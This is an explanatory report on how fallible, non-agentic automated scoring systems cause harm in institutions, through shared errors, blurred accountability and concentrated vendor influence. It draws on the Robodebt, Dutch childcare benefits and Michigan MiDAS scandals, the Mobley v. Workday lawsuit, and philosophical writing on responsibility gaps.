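# Harms from fallible, non-agentic AI systems in institutions

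## What non-agentic AI in institutions is, and three ways it is said to cause harm

Employers, welfare agencies, police forces, media platforms and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them make decisions about people. Much of this AI simply returns a score, a ranking, a match or a piece of text, and a person or an office procedure then acts on that output. Such a system is non-agentic, meaning that it does not itself pursue a goal over many steps. Critics argue that it can still do serious harm by spreading mistakes, making it unclear who is responsible for them, and giving a few people or firms influence over a great many decisions. People who study AI risk disagree about how much weight these harms deserve compared with the dangers of more autonomous AI.

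In this report, an institution is an organisation with standing power over other people's jobs, income or liberty, over what they read, or sometimes over their lives. The institution that uses a system is its deployer, and the company that supplies it is the vendor. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority" outside private life, and calls the supplier a "provider". An agency that builds a system for its own use and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

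An employer licenses a program that ranks 400 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 30. A welfare agency runs claims through a model that estimates the risk of fraud, and staff investigate the high scores. A police force submits a still from a shop camera to face-recognition software, which compares it with stored photographs and returns the most likely matches for a detective to follow up. A social media platform ranks posts by predicted interest, and its app displays them in that order. Military analysts use a program that sifts surveillance data and lists possible targets, and a commander decides whether to strike.

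In the social media case, unlike the others, nobody looks at the ranking before it takes effect. The software can be the same in both kinds of case, because whether a system advises or decides depends on how the institution uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) state that a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, becomes a decision once an institution applies it automatically.

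### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest systems run on fixed rules. A person writes every condition ("hold the payment if declared income and tax records differ by more than 10%") and the computer carries it out. Developers train a statistical model on past cases with known outcomes, and it learns which features went along with fraud, or with a successful hire. It then gives each new case a score, and staff take a closer look at cases above a threshold the deployer picks. The newest systems are language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and write replies to questions. A caseworker might ask one to summarise a long file, or to say whether the evidence in it meets a legal test.

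European law covers only part of this range. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude software that only executes rules written by people, very simple predictors, and systems that approximate long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression, two standard ways to build a risk score. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. For systems that do, the duties for high-risk uses in employment, essential services and law enforcement do not start until 2 December 2027, according to a timetable from the law firm Arthur Cox.

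Whether a system legally counts as AI makes little difference to someone who has lost a benefit. A fixed rule based on a false premise can produce as many bad decisions as a neural network. Evidence about fixed rules therefore belongs with evidence about AI if the harm comes from an institution acting on an automated output.

### The boundary with AI agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science. They define agents as systems that can take increasingly complex, goal-directed action in several domains with limited outside control. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A system with the lowest grade of autonomy can act only as its user dictates.

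Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also treat agency as a matter of degree. In their account it rises with four traits:

- underspecification: the user states a goal without stating how to reach it;
- directness of impact: the system affects the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: the system behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective;
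- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system is given the topic and does the searching, reading and writing itself.

A fraud score that stops a payment with no human check is high on directness of impact but low on planning, so it is hardly an agent, though it may be dangerous. Chan and colleagues similarly say that factory robots lack agency in their sense of the term, even though the robots run for long periods without an operator. Chatbots are harder to classify. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, since it carries out bounded tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a stand-alone version of ChatGPT among the agentic systems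 they profile. A language model that only answers a caseworker's questions fits the non-agentic description, because nothing further happens until the caseworker acts.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has criteria for listing commercial products that can serve as a practical test of whether a system is agentic. A product must work from a high-level instruction, make at least three calls to other software on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. A program that ranks job applications meets almost none of these criteria. Yet 13 of the 30 listed products are tools for automating business workflows, which vendors market to organisations, including those that already use rankings and scores.

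In 2026, non-agentic and agentic AI are often used in the same process. At the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), machine-learning models pick out anomalies in tax returns, and further data checks identify those with a high risk of fraud. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the agency is piloting an agent for the next step. The agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass the file to an employee for a decision. Jim Clifford, the official in charge, said that judgements would stay with people. Formally, the employee would still decide, but would be relying on a file assembled by software, and a summary can leave out a letter that is important to the case.

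Hiring tools also mix agentic and non-agentic steps. In October 2026 LinkedIn announced a new version of its hiring agent and said that over 20,000 companies use its agentic hiring tools. The product conducts pre-screening and also rates applicants as better or worse matches, and that rating is the kind of output a non-agentic system returns. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise describes agency as a continuum. It makes more sense to classify the steps of a process than the product as a whole. The IRS's anomaly score is non-agentic and its case-builder would be agentic, and a fault in either could lead to a taxpayer being wrongly accused.

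### The three claimed harms

**Error amplification** means that one mistake reaches many people, or the same person many times, because a system is shared or repeated. Suppose a developer links two databases by name and date of birth, and the link sometimes confuses two people. The system applies the faulty link to every case it processes. Other agencies that buy the system get the same fault, and each new check misidentifies the same people again. Human officials also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, so a person turned away by one office may succeed at the next. That becomes less likely when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, a condition known as algorithmic monoculture. However, a shared fault needs only one repair, whereas a thousand clerks would each have to change their habits, so the harm depends largely on how long the fault goes unnoticed.

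Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. AI is said to obscure accountability because several parties shape each decision. A vendor builds the model and keeps its workings confidential. A manager at the institution using the model sets the threshold for flagging a case. An official receives a flag without reasons and, short of time, follows it. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence automation bias. When the affected person complains, the official blames the system, the manager blames the vendor, and the vendor blames the manager's settings, and each account may be true.

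Some philosophers go further and argue that such cases create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Chan and colleagues hold that responsibility stays with people, even for systems far more agentic than a fraud score. The usual remedy is human oversight, which requires a person to review the output and takes staff time. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer has the resources for it. Rojas was talking mainly about IT tools with minimal privileges, which differ from benefit decisions, but a welfare office with too few staff faces the same constraint.

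Influence concentration is the claim that a few people or firms come to shape many decisions because they set a widely used system's data, thresholds or ranking. A handful of vendors supply a large share of deployers. Each vendor decides what counts as a good applicant or a suspicious claim, and that choice applies wherever its product is used, without anyone giving an order. LinkedIn reports that recruiters using its agent review 83% fewer profiles before finding qualified matches, which gives whoever designs the ranking considerable influence over which candidates recruiters see. The agent market looks even more concentrated, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on three families of underlying models.

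Market share does not by itself show influence, though, because a deployer can change the settings or ignore the output. LinkedIn also says that applicants its product rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. We can't tell from this figure whether recruiters are deferring to the rating, which would be influence, or would have chosen the same people anyway.

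Catalogues of AI risk include similar harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, under headings that include overreliance on AI and centralisation of power. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists concentrated power as a risk and unclear attribution of responsibility as a source of risk, but does not assess how plausible any entry is. Inclusion in a catalogue shows that researchers worry about a risk, but it is little evidence of how often the harm occurs.

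In the repository, Slattery and colleagues recorded whether a human or an AI system causes each risk. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was unclear or was an interaction between the two. They add that the frameworks rarely include an account of how such interaction produces harm. But harm from a non-agentic system in an institution normally involves interaction, because the system's output has no effect until someone or something acts on it.

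### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a case that the system flags wrongly, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraud risk. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are what the system is looking for, such as actual fraud. When the base rate is low enough, most of the cases that even an accurate system flags are false positives.

A hypothetical agency has 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its screening system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

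| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The screen flags 58,500 claims, and 9,000 of them, about 15%, are fraudulent. The other 85% are honest. Nothing has malfunctioned: 5% of a very large group is simply more people than 90% of a small one. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraud the screen catches and *f* the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, then the fraudulent share of the flags is

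*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 10% of claims were fraudulent, two in three of the same screen's flags would be correct, but if only 0.1% were, fewer than one in fifty would be. To make half the flags correct at the original 1%, the agency would have to reduce the share of honest claims it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.9%. Raising the threshold to do that would normally let more fraud through.

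An outsider can learn very little from a single accuracy figure. Clifford told FedScoop that the IRS is "99% accurate" in thwarting attempted identity-theft refund fraud. If that is the share of attempts the agency stops, it doesn't show how many honest taxpayers waited for a refund because they were wrongly flagged. The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. 49,500 false positives are a nuisance if a clerk makes a phone call about each one, but if the agency suspends payment before investigating, honest people go without money on 49,500 claims.

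### The human baseline

In one sense, the invented agency's screen has harmed 49,500 honest claimants. Whether it made things worse depends on the human baseline, which is how well the people or procedures that the system replaces or assists decide without it.

Suppose that before the screen was introduced, staff relied on instinct and wrongly flagged 8% of honest claims, or 79,200. The screen then spares 29,700 honest claims a needless investigation. Suppose instead that staff had time to check only 20,000 claims a year and found fraud in 1,000 of them. The screen is then about three times as precise per flag and catches nine times as much fraud, but it also sends investigators after 49,500 honest claims, up from 19,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs money recovered against innocent people investigated. The screen wrongly flags 49,500 claims in both cases, so that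 count alone cannot show whether it made things better or worse.

Complaints about AI in institutions often lack a baseline for comparison. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski relayed complaints from some employees that technologies used to process benefits claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs produce incorrect information. These complaints are a good reason to investigate, but to learn whether veterans are worse off, one would also need to know how much incorrect information staff produced when they did the same work by hand.

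An automated screen that makes fewer errors than the staff it replaced may still concentrate them on the same people, or leave those people with nobody to appeal to. These problems must also be compared with how the office actually worked before, because many offices were slow, opaque and arbitrary before they used software.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

An official inquiry or a court case can compel documents and testimony, and can establish what happened in one affair, who knew, and what they did about it. But inquiries follow disasters, so they cannot show how common disasters are. Investigative journalists can cover events that no court has examined, especially in war, but they rely on sources that readers often cannot check. Surveys and counts of reported incidents record what people notice and fear, which changes with press coverage as well as with events.

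Who should answer for a machine-advised decision is a question for conceptual analysis by philosophers and lawyers, and counting cases will not settle it. Mathematical models show what would follow if, for instance, every employer used the same ranking, but not how closely real employers resemble those in the model. Records and audits of systems in use give more direct evidence of what happens in practice, including error rates and which groups the errors affect.

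None of these isolates what the machine's advice changed. Laboratory experiments can isolate it by giving the advice to only some participants, but the claimants are invented and the participants' involvement ends with the experiment. Field trials do the same with real decisions, and natural experiments use accidents of timing or geography that gave one office the system before another. Both measure directly how people decide without the advice. They are also hard to arrange, since a trial needs an institution willing to choose at random which cases the machine assesses.

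## Official inquiries and court records: welfare debts and job applications

Much of the official record on automated decisions that went wrong comes from three welfare scandals and one ongoing lawsuit. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud, and inquiries and courts later established how this happened. The lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that screens job applicants for American employers. No court has yet decided whether its central allegation is true.

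### Robodebt

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes from 2022 to 2023. The scheme was meant to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

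The process began with a computer comparing two records of a person's earnings. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on what they had earned in it. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over the year. If the tax office's figure was higher, the department wrote to the person asking for an explanation. A mismatch was a fair reason to ask, but the department couldn't tell from an annual total when in the year the person had earned the money.

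If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the system divided their annual pay by 26 and assigned the result to every fortnight. It then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported at the time, as social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

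Take a student who works for 13 fortnights, earns A$26,000, and then spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings at all.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings that appear undeclared | not relevant, no benefit paid | A$1,000 |

The student truthfully reported zero income, so the system treats the A$13,000 as undeclared. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 (invented figures, but a typical design). The averaged income would reduce the entitlement to A$200, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and bills the student for A$3,900. Averaging also lowers the income assigned to each working fortnight by A$1,000, but this doesn't reduce the bill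 because the student received no benefit in those fortnights.

Income averaging was especially unsuited to students. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Whiteford pointed out that the method effectively assumed stable earnings all year, although the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

A government that says a citizen owes it money normally has to prove the debt. Robodebt treated a discrepancy in income records as proof unless the citizen could rebut it. Before the scheme, staff could get missing payroll details from the employer. Robodebt left this to recipients, who could not compel a former employer to provide them.

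Officials had an early warning in 2014, when lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts based only on averaging would not comply with social security law. The commission found that the proposal that went to cabinet still gave no indication that the law would have to change. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the department draft advice that was just as unfavourable, and the department never had it finalised.

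Recipients who appealed also won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on. Such a decision cancels one person's debt and binds nobody else, so fixing the fault for everyone depended on someone in charge being willing to change the scheme. The department did not appeal its losses to the tribunal's higher tier, where a published ruling would have been harder to ignore.

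*Robodebt Royal Commission*, an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes at length from Holmes's preface, in which she wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Holmes criticized the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the tribunal and the office that oversees government lawyers almost as harshly, saying none of them had presented "any hindrance" to the scheme.

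In November 2019, with a test case in the Federal Court going against it, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

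In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on averaging and began refunding the roughly A$751 million it had collected. Before the commission began, it also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The victims' lawyers later reopened that settlement using what the commission had uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. Of that, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total it had tried to collect.

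After the approval, a payout for a wrongful debt might still have reduced a victim's current benefit, because compensation counts as income unless the law provides otherwise. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the planned exemption from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed it in September. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the class action was appealing over its share.

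Victims received money more readily than individuals faced consequences for the scheme. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred some individuals for further investigation, and in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Several had already left, so the service had few ways to punish them.

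### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and checks the claim later. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it demanded the money back from tens of thousands of families, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid sum, and treated many of them as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee under Chris van Dam questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

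The case has become a standard example of algorithmic discrimination. From 2013 to 2019 the administration used a risk classification model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored new applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of its inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who opened a high-scoring file received no explanation for its score.

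The model influenced whose files officials opened, but it did not calculate the debts. Those came from the law, or from how the administration and the courts interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document only €1,300 of her €1,500 share would have to repay the full €10,000, though only €200 was in question. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also labelled parents as grossly negligent, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

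Many families also got into trouble without any score being involved. A special team targeted childminding agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their customers as a group. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on one such operation, which affected 232 families, describes how officials withheld payments first and asked for evidence later. What happened to the victims is much clearer than how many were singled out by a high score and how many by an operation like this.

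Compensation has been slow. Every parent whom the authorities recognise as a victim gets at least €30,000, and those with larger losses can claim more. The first official estimates were that around 26,000 parents were affected, but nearly 70,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. The number recognised passed 40,000 in 2025, and the government planned for the larger claims to take until 2027.

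### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Claimants then got a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often in an online account they had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the agency collected it from wages and tax refunds. Claimants who sued also alleged that MiDAS spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same averaging error that Australia built into Robodebt two years later.

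The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years and reversed about 70% of them, some 44,000. The system had made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85% of those were wrong. An employee had taken some part in the other 22,589, which had an error rate of 44%. The better-known error rate of 93% for automated findings comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

The gap between 85% and 44% may partly reflect the value of human oversight. But nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and employees may have handled the ones with more evidence. Nor is 44% a true human baseline, since those employees were working within the same automated process. Nearly half the fraud findings were false even when staff took part, so more staff involvement would probably not have solved the problem.

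The state refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could sue the agency for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

### Mobley v. Workday

More than 11,500 organisations use personnel software from Workday, a Californian company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages and that every application failed. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

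American discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

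She bases the software maker's liability on how much the software takes part in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program only applies the employer's criterion. Workday's tools, according to the complaint, recommend some candidates and reject others on grounds the employer has not specified.

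At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, to employers who do not know it does this. The lawyer conceded that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be liable either, apparently nobody would be. This problem resembles what philosophers call a responsibility gap, and Lin held that Congress had already closed it by using the word "agent" in the statute.

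In ruling on the motion to dismiss, Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. These allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts that pointed to intent. At this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a plausible claim, so the ruling is not a finding that Workday discriminated.

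Two of the allegations influenced the judge. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley had applied, which suggests that no human read the application. He had also been rejected more than 100 times by many different employers, whose "common denominator" was Workday. The second allegation is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If an ordinary applicant had a 3% chance of an interview each time (an invented rate), about one in twenty people who applied 100 times would get no interview, even without any bias. Millions of people apply through Workday, so there must be many such applicants. A run of rejections is enough to begin a lawsuit, but determining whether the screening was biased would require comparing scores across age groups or races.

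The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that this rating is not a recommendation. Judge Lin noted that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and said that a person rated "low" could count as having been denied one. Workday also objected to the possible size of the collective, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications over the period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was not a reason to avoid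 notifying applicants.

The law firm Seyfarth complains in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court gave more weight to Mobley's claims about what the products do than to Workday's evidence of what they actually do. That description is fair, but the court was following the normal procedure. At the first stage, the plaintiff needs only substantial allegations that the applicants are in a similar position, and the only consequence is that they receive a notice inviting them to join. The judge examines the evidence at the second stage, when the defendant can ask her to break up the group.

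In 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's remaining legal objections. Early in the year, according to the trade publication HR Dive, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. She dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs amend them, and on 22 June she allowed the amended claims to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that California law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. The disability claim is that the software picks up proxies for illness, such as gaps in a work history. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

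Workday won one point that may matter more than any of these. According to Law360, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot see it. Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The results of those tests would be among the best evidence of whether they do, which is the central question in the case.

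In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the two filings Workday made in response on 10 November. One opposes the new classes, and the other asks Lin to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. Two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its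 AI ever scored them.

Workday's most interesting argument compares two groups of employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the applicants report the same rejection or silence from both. If that is right, what the employers had in common in 2024 was the application form, not the AI. The comparison is rough, because the declarations come from people who joined a lawsuit because they kept being rejected, and "the same outcomes" could conceal a difference in how often they got an interview. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what had caused the rejections.

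Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members would have to sue one at a time, and few people would spend years in court over a job they might not have got anyway. The courts might then never find out whether the tools disadvantage older applicants.

### Whether the policy or the machine was at fault

On one view, people did all the damage in the three welfare cases, and the lesson is about bad government, with software only an incidental tool. Robodebt's method was division by 26. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debts, and a fixed rule like this would not count as AI under the European Commission's guidelines. Ministers wanted savings, and officials hid legal advice. In the Netherlands, judges approved the repayment rule that ruined families.

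Most of that is correct, and it means some popular remedies would not have worked. A more accurate model would not have made Robodebt lawful, and a ban on machine learning would not have applied to it. Of the three welfare systems, only the Dutch one clearly used a model that learned from data, and that model's link to the worst of the harm is the least direct of the three. Anyone who cites these scandals as evidence about modern AI in particular is claiming more than the cases support.

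However, the objection does not account for scale, which helps explain why so many people were harmed. Australian officials had used averaging by hand before 2015, but in a limited way and usually after other enquiries. The department used to start about 20,000 reviews of this kind a year. By the end of 2016, the automated system was starting about 20,000 a week. Doing that many by hand would have taken about fifty times as many clerks, and some of them would have rung an employer, learned that the student had worked only from July to December, and questioned a supervisor about it. Whiteford says he noticed the flaw in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that". Automation removed most of the chances an employee might have had to think the same about a particular file.

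The Dutch case differs in how the policy and the model contributed to the harm. The repayment rule determined how severe the consequences of a flag were, and the model influenced which families faced them. With a proportionate repayment rule, a family wrongly flagged by the model would have lost an afternoon to paperwork. Without the model, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, but officials would have selected them some other way, perhaps with less weight on nationality. The government could have reduced the harm by changing either the rule or the model, and blaming one does not seem to excuse the other.

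### How far inquiries and lawsuits can be trusted

The Robodebt commission obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface. Only an inquiry with the power to obtain such evidence could have traced a lawyer's 2014 warning to the cabinet paper that left it out. An auditor testing the system's outputs would have found the false debts, but not that people inside the department had reason to expect them. A good inquiry is better evidence of the order of events and who knew what than anything else in this field.

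Lawsuits leave a patchier record, because a court examines only what the parties put before it, and privilege can keep out the most relevant documents. Most large cases also end in a settlement, as in Michigan and Australia, and the amount reflects what each side feared from a trial as much as the harm done.

The official reports on the three scandals can't show how often such systems fail, because they would read the same whether there were ten comparable systems or ten thousand. Some failures also never reach a court. Robodebt's victims got a letter stating a sum, but a rejected job applicant usually gets a form email or no reply. Experts told Reuters that lawsuits over hiring software may be scarce partly because many applicants do not know an employer has used it.

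## Analyses of accountability: who answers for a decision a machine advised

A complete record of who knew what, like the one the Robodebt commission assembled, does not settle who should answer for the result. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about this well before machine learning became common, and an invented case helps show where they disagree.

A vendor sells a welfare agency a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a claim is fraudulent. The vendor trained it on claims from a region where few people had more than one employer, and warns on page 40 of the manual that scores for people with several employers are less reliable. The agency's director sets the threshold at 70 because that produces 300 files a week, the most the staff can review. If a claim scores above 70, payment stops once a caseworker signs. A caseworker with eight minutes per file sees "82, high risk" next to the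 name of a cleaner with three employers. The screen gives no reasons. The caseworker signs, and the cleaner, whose claim is honest, goes eleven weeks without money.

### Many hands and other barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that hand important tasks to computers. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Accountable people step forward and answer for such harms, and Nissenbaum worried that with computers involved, often nobody would. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning.

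She called one barrier the problem of many hands. The person closest to a harm is often not the person whose decision led to it. Here the caseworker signed the decision that stopped the money, but the most important choices were about training data and a threshold. Machine learning adds more people, because the vendor may have started from a model that another company trained with a third company's tools. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing a harm back through all these people and companies is a solvable technical problem.

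Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a fact of nature. This excuse has become more plausible since 1996 because every statistical model makes some errors. A vendor that promises 94% accuracy can attribute any particular mistake to the other 6%. The excuse is weak in the cleaner's case, because the manual predicted errors for people with several employers, and an expected error rate doesn't explain why the agency stopped payment before checking.

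People also blame the computer itself ("the system flagged it"). Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet caused the death but intended nothing. The remaining barrier she described is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products but disclaim liability for damage in their terms of service. The vendor probably calls the score "advisory" in its contract.

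Cooper and colleagues combine this with the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between one party and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the person harmed. The party owes the forum explanations, and the forum can question, judge and perhaps punish it. On this view, one has to establish whom the vendor is accountable to, as well as what it is accountable for. The cleaner can complain to the agency, but the vendor normally answers only to its customer.

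### Whether there is anyone to blame

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are responsible, but Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes no one is. He says responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. An operator who uses the machine as specified takes on responsibility for what it does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification.

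A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the building's traffic had changed the program. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

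*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers the harder case of an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict or control the choice, and the commanding officer's order did not determine it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so using the weapon is wrong if nobody can be answerable.

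Both arguments depend on the machine's independence, and a fraud score has very little. The vendor fixed its behaviour before delivery and could have tested it on people with three jobs. Sparrow himself says that if a manufacturer discloses a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever deploys the system anyway, so page 40 of the manual would shift much of it to the agency. The responsibility gap is therefore a weaker argument about non-agentic systems than its popularity in discussions of them suggests. (A score that the vendor retrained every month on the agency's latest findings would be closer to the lift.)

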